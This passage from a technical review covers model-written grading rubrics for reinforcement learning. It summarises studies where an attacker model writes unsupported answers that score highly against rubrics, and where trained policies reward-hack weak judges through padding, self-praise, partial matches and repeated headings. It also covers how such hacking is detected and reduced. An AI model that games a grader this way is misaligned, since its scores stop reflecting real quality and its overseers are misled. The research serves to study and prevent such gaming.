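RubricBench exaggerates the gap on everyday requests, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead judges. They kept a pair if the request was demanding, if the reasoning behind the judgment contained several errors, or if the worse answer looked better because it was at least one and a half times as long, was more neatly formatted or sounded more confident. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than chance on these pairs, so they are unrepresentative. On ordinary pairs, a mediocre rubric might often be enough.

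People also supplied both the preferences and the reference rubrics. If people tend to value candour above an ambitious attempt, the preferences and the rubrics will both reflect that, and a model with different priorities will be marked wrong. The annotators hadn't seen the answers, so they couldn't tailor their criteria to them, but they may have shared the tastes of the people who chose between the answers. Shared tastes hardly matter in the database example, where one answer makes a false claim, but they could matter more in chat, the largest category, where the better answer may depend on tone.

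The human rubrics also took more work. Two writers and a reviewer produced each one, while the model wrote its rubric alone. Extra sampling and revision failed, which suggests that more effort of the same kind would not have helped the models much. But nobody tried giving them different instructions or letting them look things up.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a neutral prompt. Each task pairs a question with a small set of documents. The question asks for a definite conclusion that the documents can't support, so an honest answer has to explain why they can't. For instance, the evidence may be too thin, or the sources may contradict each other.

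The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a scoring rubric from the question and the documents. Its prompt doesn't suggest that the question might be unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest answer that the researchers prepared in advance.
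4. A checker, also Claude Opus 5, compares the attacker's answer with a certificate, which sets out what an honest answer must say and what it must not claim.

The attack succeeds if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

In one task, the documents report no trials of whether a drug prevents an infection, but the question requires a single percentage. The model-written rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero and gave full marks on that criterion for "0.0%". The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

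The table shows how often the attack succeeded against rubrics from nine of the eleven models. The 45 hard tasks are those on which the attack had already succeeded against at least two of three reference models, so high rates are expected there.

| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
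| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| The certificate, turned into a rubric | not tested | 0% |
| One generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | not tested | 64% |

The newest models wrote the most robust rubrics. Claude improved from 13 percent with Opus 4.8 to 8 percent with Opus 5, and GPT improved from 15 percent with GPT-5.5 to 10 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. On 150 tasks, differences this small could be due to chance, but the overall trend suggests the fifth premise is becoming less true.

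No attack succeeded against the rubrics made from certificates, but this result is weakened by the checker's use of the same certificates to decide what counted as a violation. Unlike the models, whoever prepared a certificate also knew that the question was a trap. No human expert wrote a rubric under the same conditions as the models, so the result shows that better rubrics were possible, but not that a person would have written them.

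Rubrics written by seven of the eleven models did no better on the hard tasks than the generic rubric, which was the same for every task and penalised hedging. Qin and colleagues suggest that the attacker can learn from a criterion such as "state the threshold" which unsupported claim to make. A detailed rubric can therefore be worse than a crude one if its details are wrong.

The attack's success depended heavily on the type of task. Against rubrics by Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, it succeeded on 52 to 60 percent of tasks with too little evidence, but on none of the tasks whose question had a false premise. These models can apparently detect when a document contradicts the question, but are much worse at detecting when no document answers it.

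Chance also affected whether a rubric resisted the attack. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks the attack worked against some rubrics but not others. A developer who generates one rubric per task will therefore get some bad rubrics on tasks where the model could have written a good one.

Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming helped somewhat. The success rate on hard tasks fell from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67 to 49 for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was clearly larger than chance would explain, and that is without correcting for the three comparisons.

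### The checker and the attacker

These rates depend heavily on which model does the checking. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics by Claude Opus 5, along with attacks that GPT-5.5 had written and the scores that the judge had given. They then changed only the checker:

| Checker | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% |

Both of the other checkers flagged every answer that Claude flagged, plus some that Claude let through. If the stricter checkers are right, the rates of 8 to 26 percent in the main test are much too low. One of the benchmark's authors rated 40 answers without seeing Claude's verdicts and agreed with Claude on 38, which supports Claude's more lenient verdicts, but this is a small sample from a single rater. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison between models with another checker, so Opus 5's first place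 rests on its own verdicts.

The attacker makes the test harsher than ordinary use, so Qin and colleagues also tested rubrics without one. Opus wrote a rubric for each of 18 hard tasks, and Sonnet wrote five answers to each task without seeing the rubric. The judge then picked the answer with the highest score. On five tasks, none of Sonnet's answers was honest, so no rubric could have helped. On the other 13, the judge picked an honest answer every time. Overall, 28 percent of the picks were dishonest, compared with 44 percent for a random choice.

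So a rubric that fails against an attacker can still rank ordinary answers well. Training falls between these two cases. The policy never reads the rubric, but each update makes it more likely to write whatever scored well, and after many updates it may find the same weaknesses that the attacker found by reading the rubric.

### Training on rubrics that a model wrote

Model-written rubrics have worked in training where the task is well defined. In *RUBAS* (2026), Loye, Su and colleagues trained models to use software tools safely. GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for 2,353 simulated tasks to grade the model's choice of tools, the inputs it gave them, its final response and its helpfulness. Training with these rubrics lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7 to 15.9 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for a model trained with a simple rule as the reward. Qwen3-8B's score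 on a test of ordinary tool use also fell, from 83.7 to 79.5.

In one test, a user asked an agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a phone. Several comparison models deleted a banking app because the user had not opened it recently. The model trained on rubrics asked which apps to remove.

People wrote no criteria for individual tasks, but the researchers did much of the design by supplying a list of risks, the four areas to grade, and templates for criteria such as "must call this tool". GPT-5.1 filled in the details. Programs checked every kind of criterion except whether the agent had refused, so a judge had little room to misread the rubrics. Working out what a legal memo needs is a much more open problem than filling in these templates.

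Loye and colleagues also compared model-written rubrics for 200 tasks with reference rubrics that people had made by editing GPT-5.1's. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores under GPT-5.1's original rubrics differed from scores under the reference rubrics by 0.115 on average. That gap is small partly because the reference was based on GPT-5.1's rubrics. Rubrics that Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 wrote independently are better evidence, and their scores were nearly as close, at 0.127 and 0.136.

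When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics for the same tasks five times, the scores differed between versions by 0.120. Human revision therefore changed the scores about as much as having GPT-5.1 write the rubrics again. But the human revisions generally made the rubrics stricter, by tightening criteria that were vague or too permissive.

This check also doesn't measure differences between attempts at the same task, which matter most for GRPO. For each task, the researchers averaged the scores of eight attempts before comparing the rubrics, and two rubrics can give the same average while ranking the attempts in opposite orders.

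### A blind comparison on business cases

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison on professional work. It introduces a benchmark of 615 questions from 238 business school teaching cases. One question is whether a hospital should promote an excellent clinician who clashes with its collaborative culture. Each case comes with a solution written for instructors, and an automated process turned these solutions into rubrics of about 14 equally weighted criteria.

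Three people with experience of grading business cases then tested the rubrics:

1. Each grader read the case, the question and the instructor's solution, and wrote a rubric.
2. The grader used this rubric to score a model's answer.
3. Only then did the grader see the automatic rubric, and after it the score that a model judge had given.

The graders rated every automatic rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable. When they compared the automatic rubrics with their own, they considered them closely aligned or different but valid in 96 percent of cases. They preferred the automatic score to their own or thought the two equivalent in 74 percent of cases.

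The scores agreed less well than these opinions suggest. The rank correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Human and automatic scores were within ten points of each other 40 percent of the time, nearly as often as the human graders' scores were within ten points of one another (46.7 percent). In one case, the human graders' scores for the same answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

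These figures come from only ten assignments, so a few unusual answers could have changed them considerably. Approval is also a weak test, as it was for PRBench's criteria, though these graders had at least written their own rubrics first. The model judge saw the instructor's solution as well as the rubric, so it could have used the solution to fill in whatever a vague criterion left out.

The automatic scores were 6.4 points higher on average, and the model-written rubrics in the safety experiment were similarly more permissive than the revised ones. Raising every answer's score equally would do no harm in GRPO, but a rubric that omits a requirement gives an undeserved advantage to answers that don't meet it.

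RubricBench found a large gap, while this comparison found a small one. The difference in subject may play a part, but the most obvious explanation is the instructor's solution. The models in RubricBench had to work out what a good answer needed, whereas here an expert had already done so, and the automatic process and the graders only had to turn the solution into criteria.

### Giving the model something to work from

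Most practical methods therefore combine a model's labour with information from outside it. They differ in where the human contribution comes from:

| The model writes criteria from | Human contribution |
|---|---|
| A reference answer | An expert's solution to the same task |
| Documents that it searches for | The authors of those documents |
| Recorded failures | Correct answers to a set of earlier problems |
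| Rubrics for similar tasks | The experts who wrote those rubrics |

A reference answer leaves the model the least to work out. An expert does the task once, as when a senior lawyer writes a memo, and the model turns the result into criteria. Where solutions already exist, as in business schools, this takes almost no additional expert time. But the model can't always tell an essential point from a habit of the author. If the lawyer's memo happens to discuss damages before liability, the rubric might require that order.

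### Criteria from a search

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) treat writing a rubric as a research task. A model searches over several rounds for relevant facts, structural requirements and common mistakes, building on what it found in earlier rounds. It then condenses its notes into separate yes-or-no criteria, some of which cover claims an answer must not make. The reward is the share of criteria that an answer satisfies.

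For the limitation memo, such a search could find the statute, the two-year period and a court decision that settlement talks don't pause that period. Each would make a good criterion, even if the model hadn't known it beforehand. The search could also return a page from before the law changed, and the model could then write a criterion that requires four years. The search can't find what lawyers know but have never published, such as how a local judge treats late filings.

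Mei and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1,000 tasks with rubrics from different sources. The model trained with GPT-5's rubrics beat the best comparable model by 3.8 points on one test of research questions and by 3.2 on another. The comparable models had learned from 16,000 to 90,000 examples, but their training also differed in other ways, so the rubrics may not account for the whole lead.

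In another experiment, the policy searched for evidence and wrote its own rubrics without GPT-5, then trained on them. After one round it scored 57.0 percent on GPQA, the science test with an answer key, higher than the versions trained on GPT-5's rubrics or on those supplied with the benchmarks. But it got worse at tasks that require searching.

Two more rounds, with the policy writing new rubrics for each, undid most of the damage. The final version also scored higher than the one trained on GPT-5's rubrics on two broad multiple-choice knowledge tests, but it had trained for three rounds and the other for only one. The first round is the fairer comparison. In that round, the small model's own rubrics improved its science performance more than those of GPT-5, a much stronger model, but harmed another skill.

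### Criteria from past mistakes

Models may be poor at predicting mistakes, as Gunjal and colleagues suspected, but a model doesn't have to predict them if it can look at real ones. Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, built rubrics this way for coding, mathematics and chemical engineering:

1. A model attempts several hundred problems, and the researchers keep the attempts that end in a wrong answer.
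2. Another model shortens each attempt to the steps that led to the answer. This removes ideas that the first model tried and dropped, since they did no harm.
3. The second model compares the shortened attempt with the correct solution and describes what went wrong. Each entry has a keyword, a short description and instructions for recognising the error.
4. To grade a new attempt, a judge first picks the keywords that apply, then checks only the errors filed under them. If it finds any, it marks the attempt as wrong.

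The keywords keep the job manageable, because a rubric for one subject lists about 250 errors. Checking against these lists improved the judge's accuracy at recognising faulty reasoning by up to 11.6 percent, mostly because it caught more of the wrong attempts.

Sanders and colleagues then used such judges to train policies. In the best case, accuracy was 45 percent higher than after training with an ordinary model judge. A small Qwen model trained this way was nearly as accurate as when it was trained with a reward based on correct answers for every problem, although the rubric required less than a fifth as many correct answers.

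People still had to supply the answers that revealed the errors, though they didn't have to explain them. A law firm has no answer key for memos, but the corrections partners make to junior lawyers' drafts may serve a similar purpose. A model could turn a few hundred of these corrections into a list of common faults. Once the policy learned to avoid those faults, its remaining mistakes would be ones the list didn't cover, so someone would have to correct a new batch of drafts.

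### Borrowing from rubrics for similar tasks

Experts can also write rubrics for some tasks and let a model extend them to others. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested this with the physicians' rubrics from HealthBench and the research rubrics of Sharma and colleagues. For each new question, a program finds similar questions in the collection and shows the model their rubrics as examples, 20 for a health question and five for a research question.

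To measure how similar a generated rubric is to the human one, the program matches each generated criterion with the most similar human criterion, then does the same in the other direction. The first comparison shows which generated criteria the experts didn't consider necessary, and the second shows which human criteria the model missed. Without examples, Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics that captured some of the general intent but little of the clinical detail. When it was given rubrics from similar questions as examples, its rubrics were closer to the experts' and better at separating good answers from bad ones.

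That second test was fairly easy. The good answers came from physicians, and the bad ones came from a model that had been told to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions, so an answer about a rash might follow criteria for a sprained ankle. Dhole and Agichtein also used a small model, and a stronger one might need fewer examples.

In an earlier test with human rubrics, Dhole and Agichtein compared criteria written for one question with broader ones shared by many. The specific criteria helped judges most, while the broad ones often produced ties because good and bad answers both met them. Rubrics borrowed from another question can also leave out facts the new one requires. For example, an expert's criteria for one memo on a limitation period can train a model to check when the period began and what might extend it, but they don't include the fact that another state allows three years instead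 of two. The model still has to get that from a statute or from somebody who knows.

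## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric

The sixth premise is that a policy which learns to score higher also does better work. Testing a judge on a fixed set of answers can't establish this, because training changes the answers. The policy begins by writing ordinary memos. After several hundred rounds, it mostly writes the kinds of memo that the judge scored highest, including any that the judge overrated.

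*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised version of this process. Training multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the scores of the original policy's outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then with β = 1 the top-scoring tenth of those outputs makes up 15 percent of what the trained policy writes. With β = 0.1, that tenth makes up 63 percent and the bottom half less than 1 percent.

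At that point, how the judge ranks the best outputs matters far more than whether it can tell a poor memo from a mediocre one, which is mostly what a test on ordinary answers measures. If a judge ranked the better half of the outputs in exactly reverse order, the output it scored highest would be of average quality, and enough training would leave the policy no better than it was at the start.

A judge's overall accuracy also does not predict which of its mistakes a policy will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics using judges with known blind spots. The policy tended to exploit first the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy produced it before training, and how often the judge accepted it. Suppose a policy writes legal memos, and one in a thousand merely includes a statement that it is complete.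 The judge accepts nine in ten of these. One memo in fifty cites an irrelevant case, and the judge accepts three in ten of those. In a round of 256 memos, the statements of completeness earn an undeserved reward 0.23 times on average and the irrelevant cases 1.54 times, so the policy will probably learn to cite irrelevant cases.

In the main experiments, this product identified the first exploited flaw in all 12 runs where the policy exploited one, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group and so produces a large advantage. The researchers had to teach the policy the flaws beforehand, because it produced them too rarely on its own for exploitation to develop within 300 rounds.

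A rising rubric score can mislead in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the output doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. Suppose a criterion requires a legal memo to warn that settlement talks do not extend the filing deadline. A judge that credits any mention of settlement talks makes a mistake that a better judge would avoid. But if the memo gives the warning and then adds ten pages of doubtful law that no criterion covers, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly won't lower the score.

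### When the judge credits too much

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 Scale AI study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, measured the two faults separately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 scientific ones, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the results against the same rubrics.

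The two judges look fairly similar on ordinary answers. When the researchers compared their verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts on older models' answers, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80 in both, about the same as the members of the panel.

Training made the difference much larger. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

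| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the undeserved share of the policy's new credit had risen to about two thirds. This may be partly because genuine improvements had run out, leaving the judge's mistakes as the only source of new credit. But other measures got worse too. The panel's score for the same policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, the policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

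More capable policies had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of undeserved credit again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

GPT-5.4 then described what went wrong in each of 53,447 undeserved credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into groups. The table illustrates the three groups with the limitation memo.

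| What the judge did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the two-year period and its starting date, and the memo gives only the period |
| Treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to get a written extension, and the memo says only that deadlines matter |
| Accepted something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a warning that settlement talks do not stop the clock, and the memo discusses settlement talks in general |

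The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Both judges had instructions in the grading prompt to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, so instructions alone are not enough. Limiting each criterion to one requirement, as PRBench's rules do, would probably prevent many of the partial matches.

### When the rubric leaves something out

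To find faults in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy that had trained with the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions. Without them, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | After training |
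|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more of the criteria for including something also tended to contain more false claims. This was apparently because they made more claims overall, since the share of claims that were false was not linked to how many of those criteria an answer met.

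Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, so none subtracted points for a fault. A rubric can also discourage faults by rewarding answers that avoid them, but these rubrics gave little weight to that. By the researchers' count, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6 percent rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, answers met more of the criteria for containing something, up from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, but slightly fewer of those for correctness or omission, down from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

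This imbalance is hard to avoid because nobody can list every way an answer can go wrong. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many faults, but the judge must then be able to identify medical errors without a list.

The graders' preference for the original model depends partly on their instructions. Even without a rubric, the researchers prompted them to rate concision, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Graders with these instructions will naturally mark down long answers. No doctors compared the two models. They might have minded the extra length less, but they would probably have minded the fall in accuracy at least as much.

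A stronger training judge reduced this damage but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Whether this applies to expert-written rubrics

No expert wrote the rubrics in that study. They came from a collection of about 110,000 that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, generated automatically:

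1. A model reads a question, a reference answer and some general principles, and writes criteria.
2. Several models do this, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a further prompt merges their lists.
3. A model studies two of the highest-scoring answers and adds harder criteria, so that even very good answers don't get full marks.

A model trained against a rubric may have to pad its answers to satisfy every criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rubric for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence would answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. One requires the answer to use two synonyms for the condition at least twice each. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". The rubric also requires a brief, direct statement.

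Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison with HealthBench's questions and its physician-written rubrics, which give 22.5 percent of their weight to correctness and to things an answer should avoid. The pattern was the same but weaker. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.42, concision by 1.38 and the overall rating by 0.24. Graders with the rubrics agreed with graders without them on 58.5 percent of the questions where both had a preference, compared with 27.8 percent for the automatic rubrics.

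However, the physicians' rubrics served only to grade the answers, and the policy had still trained on the automatic ones. The repeat shows that an expert rubric can also favour answers that other graders consider worse, but it doesn't show what a policy would learn by training on expert rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues did train on physicians' rubrics, but they tested the result with more rubrics of the same kind, which couldn't reveal anything that both sets of rubrics omitted. Separately, a judge can misread a loosely worded criterion no matter who wrote it.

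### Planting a bias in the judge

Reward hacking is hard to date in ordinary training, because nobody knows the true quality of the outputs and a judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that gets around this by adding a known bias. The reward is

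rubric score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the output has a feature chosen by the researchers and 0 otherwise. The policy learns from the total, and the researchers track the two parts separately. They date the start of reward hacking to the step at which the total has pulled away from the rubric score and the feature has become common among high-scoring outputs. Because the exact step depends on where they set the thresholds, they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result.

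The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks with four features: certain words, blessings, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. The table gives the step at which hacking began, with an odds ratio in parentheses.

| Rewarded feature | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Blessings | Did not occur | 68 (1.02) |
| A fixed format | 301 (0.86) | Did not occur |
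| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in successful answers. Features with high ratios generally became common sooner, presumably because training reinforced them along with the good answers they appeared in. With only six cases, this relationship is only suggestive. In the two settings without hacking, the researchers suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. This explanation fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that a policy learns a flaw only if it already produces it.

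Self-praise took the longest to appear but reduced performance the most. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On an instruction-following test, the scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most natural biases, so the timing here doesn't predict when biases would appear in other training runs. Varying the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 changed when features appeared, but those with low ratios still tended to appear later.

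Because the environment supplies a date for the hacking, it can also test detection methods. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent only the training log, with the prompts, outputs, total scores and rubrics. The agent dates the hacking but doesn't correct it, and the best version was off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. A single answer that praises itself can look harmless until somebody compares early answers with late ones.

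### Better judges and more penalties

A stronger judge is the best-supported remedy for undeserved credit, and it takes no extra human work. It cut the share of undeserved new credit in the medical run from as much as 65 percent to about 20 percent. In Li and colleagues' work, replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-OSS-120B raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 60.3 to 66.2. The obstacle is cost, because a training run needs a verdict on every attempt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Yang and colleagues used to check their results, costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

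Criteria that penalize faults address omissions in a rubric, but there is little evidence of how much they help. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest them as a next step but did not test them. HealthBench has more of these criteria and showed a milder effect, but its different questions could also explain that. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing such criteria made no difference, but models had written the criteria they tested.

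This remedy would benefit most from further expert work, because a lawyer who has corrected many junior colleagues knows which false statements about limitation periods are tempting.

### Dropping criteria at random

In Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues leave the rubric unchanged but remove a random share of its criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A heading that satisfies "well-organized" earns no reward for it at steps where that criterion is removed.

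Suppose one memo leads a rival by 4 points because it meets a single criterion worth 4, and another leads by 4 because it meets four criteria worth 1 each. If the program drops each criterion half the time, both leads average 2, but the first is either 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for outputs that rely on one criterion than for outputs that are better in many ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

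They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to different questions, using different rubrics. The table shows the share of points Sonnet gave the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best check | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best check | Science, steps 400–600 |
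|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the score Claude gave the policy's answers in medicine peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers climbed to 72 percent. On the training questions, GPT-4o-mini was giving the policy 98 percent of the available points. Answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science all of them reached the length limit. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2023 in policies trained against preference models.

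Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. After peaking, the science score fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have produced a much better model than training with dropout to step 600.

The gains in medicine are also uncertain, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, which averaged 23.2 without dropout and 26.2 and 23.1 in two runs with half the criteria dropped, so the second run showed no gain. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are larger and less likely to be due to chance.

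Dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than keeping them all. A method that shifts weight towards the criteria on which the current answers differ most also scored slightly lower than keeping them all, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

Automatic rubrics often repeat criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria test for the same thing and the program independently drops each half the time, all three disappear together in only one round out of eight. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which raised the score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three policy sizes.

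None of this requires human work beyond the original rubric. But dropout can't add a requirement that the rubric lacks.

### Sharpening rubrics on the best answers

If mistakes about the best outputs do the most harm, a rubric should be most precise about those. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each question, then improve it:

1. Strong models write a pool of answers to the question.
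2. A judge scores the pool with the current rubric, and a program picks the top two answers.
3. GPT-4.1 looks for what distinguishes the two and adds or refines criteria accordingly.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric.

In one medical example, two very good answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion for stating that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them had done.

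The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with different versions of the rubrics. The table gives each trained model's scores on two benchmarks with expert rubrics and the share of comparisons it won against Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

| Rubric for training | Wins, health | HealthBench | Wins, finance | PRBench, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
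| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined on four varied pairs of great answers | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the policy may partly have learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmark scores, which depend less on GPT-4.1, also improved. In longer runs, refining the rubrics delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined only late.

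Even the refined rubrics were poor at ranking strong answers. For pairs of strong answers, their scores matched GPT-4.1's preference 47.9 percent of the time, up from 40.3 percent before refinement. Ties counted as failures.

Nobody wrote criteria by hand, but the method needs answers better than the policy's own. Stronger models can supply them for a small policy. A company training the strongest model might have to ask specialists for them, which would be new human work, though different from writing rubrics.

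### Revising the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can't anticipate habits that appear only during training. One is self-praise, such as an answer that introduces its own advice as the most relevant, which can persuade a judge that the advice really is relevant. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with human-written rubrics, including experts' rubrics for science and mathematics problems, and add to them at every step:

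1. The current policy and an earlier version of it each answer a question eight times.
2. A model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the important ones into weighted criteria and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge scores the policy's answers with the original criteria and the new ones together.

The researchers show that, in a simplified model, the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding the missing criteria lowers the limit on the error. On several tests, including held-out questions with purely human rubrics, the method outperformed fixed rubrics by up to 8 percent. These tests measured general performance, not how much reward hacking the new criteria prevented.

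The method also can't detect an omission shared by every answer, because its prompt instructs o3-mini to base each new criterion on one of the two answers and not to bring in its own knowledge. If every memo omits the limitation period, that requirement has to come from the original rubric.

Later methods give models more control over the rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model alongside the policy, on the grounds that a fixed rubric can be too strict early in training, when every answer fails, and too easy later, when every answer passes. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the criteria became more concrete as training went on. But a model that can rewrite the criteria could also weaken them. *AMARIS* (2026) guards against this with anchor criteria that the model is not allowed to change, and *MetaRubric* revises criteria in response to the policy's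 errors while preserving what the initial rubric was meant to require. An expert could write the anchor criteria once and let a model write the rest. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts, so developers could combine it with any of these methods.

### Stopping in time

Since quality often peaks and then declines, a developer could use the version of the model saved at the peak. But the training score doesn't show when quality peaks. Mahmoud and colleagues found that with the weak judge, the training score kept rising until the end of the run, or almost the end.

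They propose a signal that needs no other judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy answers a question with the rubric in its prompt. A program then measures how probable the policy finds that answer with the rubric and without it. The gap is the average of

log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric

over ten answers to each of 300 questions. Suppose the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, so the gap is −0.4. If training later raises the first figure to −1.2, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy now writes more like a model that has read the rubric, even when it hasn't. When the gap stops shrinking, the policy has stopped learning what the rubric asks for, whatever the judge's score may be doing.

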